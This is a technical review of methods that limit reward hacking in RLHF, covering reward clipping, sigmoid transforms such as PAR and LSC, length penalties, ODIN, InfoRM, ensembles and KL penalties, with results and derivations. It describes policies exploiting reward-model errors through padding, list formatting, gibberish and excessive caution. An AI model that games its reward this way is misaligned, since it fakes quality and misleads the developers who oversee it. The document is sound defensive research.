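Reward clipping began as a convenience for researchers teaching programs to play Atari games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that they could use one learning rate for games with very different scores. They acknowledged that the program could then no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

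PPO clips probability ratios, so a response with an extremely high reward gains only a little probability in one round of updates. But the response keeps gaining probability in the next round, so this clipping can't replace a limit on the reward.

### Ways to limit a reward

Developers apply several formulas to the reward model's score $r$ before training on it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. The table below shows what each of the five does to scores of 0, 2, 4 and 8.

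| Method | Formula | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | $\min(r, c)$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Running clip | $\text{clip}(r,\ \mu-s,\ \mu+s)$ | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Min-max scaling | $\dfrac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid centring (LSC) | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{.85})$ | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| Preference As Reward (PAR) | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}^{m})$ | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.998 |

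$\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards during training, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are their running minimum and maximum. $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ is the score of the $m$-th of $M$ answers that the reference policy gives to the same prompt, and $r_{\text{ref}}^{.85}$ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference policy's scores on that prompt. The invented figures are based on a ceiling of 5, a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1.5, a range from −2 to 8, an 85th percentile of 3, and one reference answer that scores 2.

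Min-max scaling only changes the reward's units, so an exploit keeps its whole relative lead. The gap between the answers that scored 8 and 4 is still twice the gap between the answers that scored 4 and 2. Scaling does change the KL penalty's weight relative to the reward. Shrinking ten raw points to one has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying $\beta$ by ten.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives LSC by defining a good answer as one that a rater would prefer to a reference answer. The paper's target policy gives each response with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good})^{1/\beta}$. The optimum formula produces that policy only if the reward is $\log P(\text{good})$, which under the Bradley-Terry model is $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$.

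They illustrate the effect with two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. If $\beta=1$ and the two answers are equally likely before training, training on the raw reward makes the second 10 times as likely as the first, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. With the LSC transformation, the ratio is 1.01. With $\beta=0.1$, the raw reward would give a ratio of about ten billion, and LSC would give 1.1.

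In their PPO experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, LSC beat the raw reward at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model. It also reduced two known exploits: formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. Both parts of the formula were necessary. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the shift depends only on the prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference score did worse than the raw reward.

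PAR drops the logarithm, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would prefer the answer to the reference answer. LSC and PAR treat good answers similarly but differ on bad ones. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 points under LSC but only 0.009 under PAR, so PAR provides little incentive to improve the very worst answers. The GR³ length method uses the same sigmoid on its chat rewards.

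### What a bound buys

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and $B$. In the optimum formula, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ then lies between 1 and $\exp(B/\beta)$ for every response. So does the divisor $Z(x)$, which is the average of that factor over the reference policy's responses. Dividing by a number that is at least 1 cannot raise a probability, so

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\le\;\exp(B/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

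Taking logarithms and averaging shows that the KL divergence is at most $B/\beta$ nats.

Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million responses, and let $\beta = 0.5$. With $B = 5$, training can multiply the exploit's probability by at most $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the exploit makes up at most about 2% of the optimal policy's responses. With $B = 10$, the maximum multiplier is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, which is too large to limit how often the exploit appears. Halving $\beta$ would have the same effect as doubling $B$, because the maximum multiplier depends only on the ratio $B/\beta$.

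The 2% figure is a worst case that assumes the exploit scores the maximum and every other response scores zero. If ordinary answers score 3 points, the exploit can score only 2 points more under $B=5$, and its share stays near 0.005%. Under $B=10$ it can score 7 points more, and its share reaches 55%. A useful limit is therefore just above the score of ordinary good answers.

The same inequality holds for a whole class of responses, but it gives much less protection there. If 5% of the reference policy's answers contain padding, the share of padded answers can rise to 51% even with $B = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Bounds protect well against rare and bizarre exploits, but a length penalty works better against a common behaviour like padding.

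Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested caps without any training. At each step, they steered Qwen3-8B by adding each candidate token's reward, divided by $\beta$, to its log-probability. GPT-4 then compared the steered and unsteered models' answers to 300 prompts. With weak steering ($\beta=2$), the uncapped reward caused no visible exploitation. With stronger steering (smaller $\beta$), the reward model's average score rose, but the steered model's share of wins and ties fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 5 raised that share, and with a cap of 2, exploitation did not appear even at $\beta=0.5$.

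Their guarantee is weaker than the one above because the cap applies to each token separately, so the total reward can grow with the length of the response. They prove that the KL divergence is at most $TB/\beta$ for a response of $T$ tokens. With 128 tokens, $B=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, the bound is 512 nats, which is far too loose to explain the good result.

Process rewards score each step of a solution, so a model may gain reward through repetition or needless length. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two methods meant to prevent this, one that caps each step's reward and another that bounds the change in reward between neighbouring steps. If training adds up the step rewards, a positive cap is not enough on its own, because a hundred needless steps capped at 0.5 each can still earn a total reward of 50.

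### Rare errors of enormous size

The case for bounding the reward is clearest when the reward model occasionally makes very large errors. Kwa and colleagues call an error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. To prove that a KL penalty cannot contain such errors, they construct a policy that almost always copies the reference policy but very occasionally gives a response with an extreme score.

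For example, suppose a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.15 nats. If it instead gives responses that score above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward again rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The true reward hardly changes, because nearly all the responses are what the reference policy would have written.

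A ceiling of 10 on the reward removes this opportunity. Giving the extreme responses 1% of the time now adds at most 0.1 points to the average reward, and giving them once in 100,000 times adds at most 0.0001. Kwa and colleagues conclude that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, but the bound has to apply to each response. If developers instead pass the policy's average reward through a sigmoid, the problem gets worse. Once the average is high enough to saturate the sigmoid, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the KL divergence, and the easiest way to do that is to rely on ever rarer and more extreme responses.

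Real reward models may not make such errors. Kwa and colleagues scored random text with two reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and text from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. Their sampling and search don't rule out worse errors, and both reward models are old.

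Light tails do not prevent overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 2 to middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. Selecting for higher and higher scores eventually favours middling answers, because large noise produces an extreme score more often than real quality does. They suspect that this kind of dependence between error and quality explains the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

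A bound does not correct errors of this kind. In the worked example on length, the unpenalised scores were 3.0 for A, 3.1 for the padded answer B and 4.6 for C, the best answer. A ceiling of 5 leaves these scores unchanged, so B still beats A. A ceiling of 3 gives all three answers the same score, which removes B's false lead over A but also removes C's deserved lead over both.

### The PAR experiments

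Fu and colleagues' study of PAR is the fullest comparison of these formulas. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, on about 33,000 examples from Ultrafeedback-Binarized and 43,000 from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, both public preference datasets. The reward model, built from the same base model, picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. In place of human judges, DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, compared each policy's answers with those of the starting policy, with each pair shown in both orders.

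In their first experiments, strengthening the KL penalty by raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 gave a higher win rate and a lower reward-model score. Separately lowering a fixed reward ceiling had a similar effect. This fits the optimum formula, since both changes reduce $B/\beta$.

They then compared PAR with seven other defences. Four transform the reward: the running clip, min-max scaling, LSC, and rescaling by the running mean and standard deviation. The other three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models (here, five). ODIN has separate outputs for quality and length, and trains the policy only on the quality output. The last adds a penalty for large scores to the reward model's training loss.

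The table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 for policies trained on Ultrafeedback-Binarized. "Best checkpoint" is the saved model with the highest win rate on the study's own test set.

| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint | Mean length after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 899 |
| PPO with raw reward | 0.1% | 70.5% | 2,008 |
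| ODIN | 0.0% | 69.0% | 3,672 |
| Penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 69.4% | 1,868 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% | 3,183 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 70.6% | 3,096 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 72.2% | 1,556 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% | 1,073 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% | 1,207 |

Six of the nine trained policies performed worse than the starting policy after one epoch (one pass through the prompts), and five of those six had win rates near zero. The policy trained on the raw reward answered a request for slides on chip design with phrases such as "fuse captivating cosmic threads". PPO's ratio clipping was active throughout and did not prevent this. Fu and colleagues then trained with the three best methods for a second epoch. Only PAR held its win rate, while min-max scaling and WARM declined.

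The best checkpoints, however, all score between 69% and 72%, with PAR's slightly below that of ordinary PPO on the raw reward. PAR's benefit was that the policy stayed good for longer, which gave a developer more time to stop training. With a reliable judge and frequent tests, stopping ordinary PPO early would have worked about as well. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they regard exploitation as "ultimately unavoidable" if training runs long enough. One reason to believe them is that a sigmoid never becomes completely flat, so an answer that scores 9 always earns slightly more than one that scores 6.

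The optimum formula cannot explain why PAR kept working. The main runs used a KL coefficient of 0.005, and PAR's reward is at most 1, so $\exp(B/\beta)$ is $e^{200}$, which is too large to constrain the policy in practice. PAR must have helped by slowing the approach to a bad optimum. With several other methods, the win rate began to fall once the reward model's score reached about 6, but the score never got that high under PAR or min-max scaling. Both methods shrink the reward while leaving the KL coefficient unchanged. PAR's slope is at most 1/4, so a small difference in score counts at most a quarter as much against the KL penalty as it would untransformed. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much of the benefit comes from the sigmoid's shape and how much from weaker optimisation.

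Some evidence suggests that the shape of the bounding function matters. Sigmoid-like functions did better when Fu and colleagues first subtracted a reference score, which places the start of training on the steepest part of the curve. With a steeper sigmoid, shifted so that it rose slowly and then levelled off abruptly, the model learned more slowly and still exploited the reward later. PAR did as well with one reference answer per prompt as with ten, so it adds little computation.

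The running clip probably failed because its limit moves, though this is an inference that Fu and colleagues did not test. The limit is one standard deviation above the running mean, so when the policy finds an exploit and its rewards rise, the limit rises too. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the clip caps rewards at 3.5. Once typical answers score 6 with the same spread, the cap is 7.5. Min-max scaling has a milder form of this weakness, because the highest score so far always maps to 1 and a new high lowers the scaled reward for the previous one. A fixed ceiling does not move, and neither does PAR's reference score, because it comes from a frozen model. Freezing the clip's limits at the start of training would be a simple test of this explanation.

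As a length penalty, the training procedure also subtracted 0.01 from the score for every token beyond 300 before applying the sigmoid. That order weakens the penalty for high-scoring answers. An extra 100 tokens lower the PAR reward from 0.998 to 0.993 for an answer that scores 6 points above the reference, but from 0.50 to 0.27 for an answer level with the reference. Subtracting the penalty after the sigmoid would lower both rewards by the same amount.

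### The variance theorems

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's stability to lower variance. PPO's value network, or critic, learns by regression to predict the reward, and very large rewards make this harder. Poor predictions lead to unstable advantages and overly aggressive updates. In their runs, the critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with the raw reward.

Their first theorem concerns the return $G_t$, the sum of rewards from token $t$ onwards, with each later reward discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$. If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1 and $\gamma<1$, then

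$$\mathrm{Var}(G_t)\;\le\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The experiments used $\gamma = 1$, where this bound is infinite. However, PAR's reward is given only once, at the last token, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1/4. The KL penalty at each token can still add variance.

The second theorem starts from a hypothetical setup in which the reward is a single yes-or-no verdict from a rater, who prefers the policy's answer with probability $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$. Replacing the random verdict with that probability removes the noise from sampling and leaves the average update unchanged. Fu and colleagues prove that no other reward with the same average gives a less noisy policy update. The result is correct, but it does not compare PAR with the raw reward, a fixed ceiling or LSC, because their averages differ from PAR's. It shows only that, if the sigmoid is the target, computing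 it directly gives less noisy updates than sampling it. Neither theorem concerns errors in the reward model, and the policy can still learn to exploit those errors when its updates have low variance.

Reports on large training runs show that developers use these methods, but not how much they help. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a large reasoning model, lists reward shaping, value clipping and normalisation among the techniques that made training less sensitive to extreme rewards. MiniMax also began recalibrating the reward model as soon as monitoring showed that the policy was writing longer outputs to gain reward.

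### What a bound costs

The Atari work shows the basic drawback of clipping, which is that it erases differences between rewards. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost brings at least 100 points and eating a pellet 25, and *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that clipping makes the two identical to the learning program. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) makes the same point about rewards of 1 and 1,000. With language models, clipping erases differences among the best answers, because a competent answer and an outstanding one receive the same reward if both score above the ceiling. Smooth functions keep the order but leave very little difference between high scores. Under PAR, moving from 4 points above the reference to 6 adds 0.016 to the reward.

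In some tasks, the rare large values matter most. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping them would remove any incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how capping the reward affected scores on a second dataset, using two ways of steering Qwen3-8B. With one, capping raised the average score slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. With the other, it lowered the score from 3.10 to 2.96, almost exactly what the model scored with no steering. The reward model that guided the steering also produced these scores, so they measure how much signal the cap removed, not how much true reward was lost.

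They also prove that if the reward model is accurate and developers may choose any reward between 0 and $B$, the best choice is to give $B$ to every answer better than the resulting policy's average answer and 0 to every other. Raising one answer's reward lowers the probability of all the others by the same proportion, which helps exactly when that answer is better than average. Collapsing differences in reward therefore does no harm in this idealised case, provided that the dividing line falls at the average, but a plain ceiling usually puts it somewhere else.

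The result depends on an accurate reward model. If the model is inaccurate, an exploit just above the dividing line receives the full $B$. In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that very steep functions did worse when $B$ was large, so they recommend a sigmoid centred on the estimated dividing line. The sigmoid scored 3.40 and 3.37 with the two ways of steering, higher than both the raw and the capped rewards.

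A fixed ceiling can also be too low for some prompts and too high for others, because the reward scale has no natural zero and ordinary answers score differently from prompt to prompt. With a ceiling of 5, the policy learns nothing from a prompt whose ordinary answers score 6, because they all receive a reward of 5. If ordinary answers to another prompt score −2, an exploit can still raise the reward by 7 points. Subtracting a reference score for each prompt before clipping fixes this, but requires generating and scoring at least one reference answer per prompt.

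Fu and colleagues' data suggest how to choose the reward limit. They compared the reward model's predicted preference for the policy's answers with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. For all the methods that transform the reward, the two measures matched fairly well until the predicted preference passed 0.8, after which the win rate dropped. A preference of 0.8 means the policy's answer scores only about 1.4 points higher than the reference answer. This threshold comes from one small reward model and one judge, but a developer can plot the same curve for another reward model, using a few hundred judged comparisons at successive checkpoints, and set the limit near the point where the win rate starts to drop.

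### Bounds under group normalisation

GRPO weakens many of these methods because it normalises each group's rewards after they are transformed, which cancels any transformation of the form $ar+b$ with $a$ positive. Fu and colleagues confirmed this in training, where min-max scaling, one of the better defences under PPO, made almost no difference under GRPO.

A sigmoid does not cancel, but much of its effect does. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 6, 7, 8 and 9.

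| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Advantage from raw reward | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Sigmoid centred on 2 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Advantage from sigmoid | −1.64 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Ceiling of 7.5 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Advantage from ceiling | −1.63 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The sigmoid compresses a range of 3 points into 0.017, but dividing by the standard deviation almost completely reverses this. The gap between the highest and lowest advantage is 2.56, compared with 2.68 for the raw rewards. The curve's shape still changes the spacing between responses, reducing the fourth response's lead over the third from 0.89 to 0.23. If the fourth is an exploit, that is a real improvement, but the exploit still has the largest advantage in the group. The ceiling removes its lead entirely. However, a ceiling below 6 would make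 all four rewards equal, and the group would then contribute nothing.

Dividing by the standard deviation also breaks the $\exp(B/\beta)$ guarantee, because GRPO keeps the KL penalty outside the rescaled reward. The standard deviation of the four sigmoid values is about 0.0067, so the division enlarges the reward roughly 150 times relative to the KL penalty, as though the developer had cut $\beta$ by that factor. The factor grows as a group's rewards get closer to the bound.

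GRPO imposes a limit of its own. In a group of $G$ responses, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, however extreme the reward. Fu and colleagues used groups of five, so even a response that scored 1,000 while the other four scored 0 would have had an advantage of 2. This may partly explain why they saw no exploitation under GRPO, even with the raw reward. The win rate declined slightly late in training, but the reward model's score declined with it, and PAR was only slightly better than the raw reward. Their own explanation is that GRPO has no critic for large rewards to destabilise. In either case, the finding does not hold for GRPO in general, since plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen's answers in Li and colleagues' experiments.

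To preserve a sigmoid's effect under GRPO, developers can skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Weng and colleagues did in their length experiments. The four advantages then range from −0.011 to 0.006, and a group whose answers all score far above the reference hardly changes the policy. Most of the update comes from groups with answers scoring both above and below the reference.

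## What happens when these defences are tested side by side?

Researchers have tested length penalties and reward clipping against each other and against other defences, such as ensembles of reward models. The results depend heavily on the experimental setup, so a single win rate is weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

### Why a single win rate can mislead

Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so a defence that removes padding can lower a policy's win rate even if the answers improve. Judges can also share the reward model's other errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and then with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more exploitation than the one with the larger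 reward model.

Every defence has settings to tune, so unequal tuning can also distort the comparison. A method that gets forty tuning attempts will usually beat one that gets four, partly by luck. With 300 test prompts, chance alone moves a win rate by about three points. If those errors were independent, the best of ten equally good runs would score, on average, more than four points above its true win rate.

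A stronger defence also often means less optimisation, which may explain part of PAR's advantage. If so, a shorter run without the defence might have reduced exploitation just as much.

Researchers partly address this by comparing each method's whole front. They train each method at many settings and plot each policy's quality against its average response length. A policy is on the front if no other policy from that method does at least as well at the same or a shorter average length. Suppose method P gives a win rate of 55% at 220 tokens and 62% at 280, while method Q gives 60% at 250. P has the highest win rate, but interpolating between its two points gives about 58.5% at 250 tokens, so Q does better at that length.

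A Pareto front of quality against length does not show exploits that leave length unchanged, such as formatting everything as a list. Plotting quality against KL divergence covers those too, but a policy partway through training may have lower quality than another policy at the same divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty and plotted only the final policies.

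Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out how high such a front can go. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the gain in reward is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right]$$

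This follows from the optimum formula, which gives $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})=r/\beta-\log Z$. Averaging this over $\pi^*$ gives the first divergence, averaging its negative over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the second, and $\log Z$ cancels in the sum. On a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling came close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. So when a defence raises a PPO front, some of the gain may come from more efficient training rather than from a reward that is harder to exploit.

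### The ODIN grid search

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built their study around fronts of quality against length. They trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that drops the value network and compares each response's reward with that of the policy's greedy answer. Their reward model learned from 22,065 comparisons in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with the original Vicuna's, and the researchers computed a win score:

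$$\text{win score}=50+100\times\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{n}$$

This scale doubles differences compared with a win rate that counts ties as half a win. A policy that wins 40% of comparisons and loses 30% has a win score of 60, but a win rate of 55%.

Chen and colleagues' PPO grid had 324 combinations of learning rate, KL penalty, ratio clipping, responses per round and reward limit, but they did not finish all the runs with the weakest KL penalty. Each run took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Chen and colleagues tested length penalties in a smaller set of runs.

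| Setting | Values tried with PPO | Effect on the front |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.0025 to 0.02 | Stronger penalties held length down but also lowered the win score. With reward clipping, the strength mattered little. |
| PPO's ratio clipping | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | Without reward clipping, tighter limits gained about 2.5 points. With it, both 0.1 and 0.4 beat 0.2. |
| Responses per round | 32, 64, 256 | Larger rounds, which reuse responses from an outdated policy, gave longer answers and lower scores near the starting length. |
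| Reward limit (either side of zero) | none, 2, 4 | Some limits beat no limit near the starting length, but only with careful tuning. |
| Length penalty per token | 0.00005 to 0.001 | The penalty raised the front, though less than ODIN's reward model did. |

Chen and colleagues looked for simple tuning rules but found none. The best results with the ordinary reward model came from tuning every setting together, and the best value of one setting changed with the others. Some of this variation may be noise, because a difference of 2.5 points in win score is only 1.25 points of ordinary win rate, which is less than the sampling error for a single policy. The harm from clipping too hard was clearer. With ReMax, a limit of 1 hindered learning because better answers no longer received higher rewards.

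The finding that length penalties help is compatible with that of Singhal and colleagues, whose reward never rose under a length penalty on two datasets. A penalty can hold the reward down and still improve the quality of answers at a given length, which is what a Pareto front measures. Singhal and colleagues also scaled their penalty by the running spread of the rewards, whereas Chen and colleagues tuned a constant. Chen and colleagues tried nothing above 0.001 per token, which takes only 0.1 points off the reward for an extra 100 tokens, so a larger penalty might have done better.

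### A reward model with a disposable length score

Chen and colleagues concluded that the length signal should come out of the reward model itself. ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, and fits their sum to the raters' choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Two further terms separate them:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q,\ell)\big|-\rho(r_L,\ell)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

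Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a training batch, $\ell$ is the response length, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights that produce the two outputs. Minimising the first term pushes the correlation between $r_Q$ and length towards zero and raises the correlation between $r_L$ and length. Minimising the second term makes the two outputs depend on different directions in the model's internal representation. The researchers also normalise the weights, because otherwise training could satisfy both terms by shrinking $W_Q$ to zero. When they train the policy, they discard $r_L$ and use only $r_Q$, so policy training has no extra coefficient to tune.

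With ODIN, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At 210 tokens and above, ODIN's front was higher than the ordinary reward model's with both PPO and ReMax. This result is more convincing because the ordinary model's runs included reward clipping and length penalties and used more compute, so luck should have favoured them. Eight college students compared answers from policies matched for average length. At all three lengths tested, they preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

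ODIN still favours longer answers, even though its quality score has almost no correlation with length. On pairs where people chose the shorter answer, ODIN agreed with them 45% of the time, up from 39% for the ordinary model. People chose the longer answer in the other 66% of test pairs, where ODIN agreed with them 82% of the time and the ordinary model 87%. Together, these figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. This is probably because the loss measures correlation mostly between answers to different prompts, so the quality score can still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

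A length penalty leaves padding behind as well. When asked to prove that 3+5=9, a policy trained with PPO and a length penalty corrected the sum, then called it a basic fact, said it was glad to help and invited more questions. Its response used 69 tokens, while ODIN's policy corrected the sum in 18. This is one chosen example, but it is what one would expect from a weak penalty.

### Later tests

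Later studies were less favourable. ODIN failed in Fu and colleagues' comparison with PAR, and it undervalued useful length in Bu and colleagues' tests. Simple length penalties did badly in Li and colleagues' tests. Fu and colleagues also saw answers grow fourfold in length with ODIN. Chen and colleagues' PPO runs could not have shown that much growth, because Vicuna's answers already averaged 220 tokens and responses were cut off at 512.

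*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares a broader set of other defences. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short random vector and computes the reward from that vector. Training penalises the information the vector carries, measured as the KL divergence of its distribution from a standard normal. The model therefore tends to keep only features that help predict raters' choices. Length is one such feature, so this objective does not guarantee that the length bias disappears, but policies trained from Llama2-7B with InfoRM gave much shorter answers than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

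In an earlier simulation in *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the gold score kept rising under InfoRM after it had started to fall under an ordinary reward model. In the 2025 study, GPT-4 took the place of a gold model and judged policies trained with PPO from four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on equal numbers of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives InfoRM's wins minus its losses, in percentage points, against three opponents. For each base model, "best ensemble" is the strongest of three ensembles.

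| Base model | Ordinary, helpful | Ordinary, harmless | KL penalty, helpful | KL penalty, harmless | Best ensemble, helpful | Best ensemble, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.6 | 56.0 | 54.5 | 6.5 | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | −2.2 | 14.5 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 4.7 | 20.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 | 63.8 | 47.4 | −8.1 | 12.8 | 29.7 |

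InfoRM beat every other way of building the reward model. However, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did about as well as InfoRM on harmlessness prompts, and did better with two of the four base models. On helpfulness prompts, it lost to InfoRM by at least 47 points.

Some exploitation remained under InfoRM. On harmlessness prompts, where typical exploits include excessive caution, its win rate still fell late in training. Miao and colleagues noticed that answers which GPT-4 had marked as exploits lay far from the starting policy's answers in InfoRM's vector space. They therefore subtracted a penalty proportional to the distance

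$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

where $s$ is the response's vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's vectors. With this penalty added, InfoRM beat the KL-penalised policy on harmlessness prompts for all four base models, by 7 to 27 points.

These results compare single policies rather than Pareto fronts. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers cannot easily explain InfoRM's lead over the ordinary reward model, since InfoRM's answers were shorter, but it could affect the comparison with the KL penalty, which also limits length. The mix of training prompts matters too. In another experiment, with two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, InfoRM led the KL-penalised policy by 33 points on harmlessness. The main comparison includes neither ODIN nor a length penalty, so it does not rank InfoRM against either.

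### Ensembles with conservative scoring

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five models score an exploit 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score an ordinary answer 2.5. The exploit's average is 3, so averaging favours it. Its lowest score is 2, and its average minus half the variance is 1, so the two more conservative rules favour the ordinary answer.

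Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement among raters. With PPO, conservative ensembles alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, and performance fell considerably. Ensembles of four or five models did better than ensembles of three, but five did little better than four.

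Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five reward models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times to compare ensembles that shared their pretraining with ensembles that did not. In best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, separately pretrained ensembles gave a win rate of 90.0%, against 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Reinforcement learning still found exploits that every reward model in an ensemble scored highly. About 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

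The two studies' results probably differ largely because of their labels. A shared human preference for longer answers pushes every reward model in the same direction, whereas randomly flipped labels do not. If the gold model in a simulation has the same bias, it will count padding as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained to convergence at each KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked scores during training. The explanation based on labels is consistent with a proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. They show that if the members' errors are unbiased, a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches the policy that the true reward would produce, while errors that the members share persist.

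The studies also disagree about conservative scoring, so a developer can't assume that the most cautious rule is the safest. Coste and colleagues found that plain averaging led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between the scoring rules, with averaging usually at or near the top. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, taking the lowest score worked best with the two Llama models and averaging worked best with Mistral and Qwen, on all four test sets.

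### A stronger KL penalty, or stopping early

Strengthening the KL penalty requires no new model or labels, and it acts on every exploit at once. How much it holds back improvement varies a great deal. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping sooner on the same curve. Chen and colleagues and Coste and colleagues found that penalties strong enough to prevent exploitation also limited improvement. Miao and colleagues' harmlessness results are the main exception. Coste and colleagues' ensembles show that a penalty also combines well with a better reward model, because the better model allows a weaker penalty.

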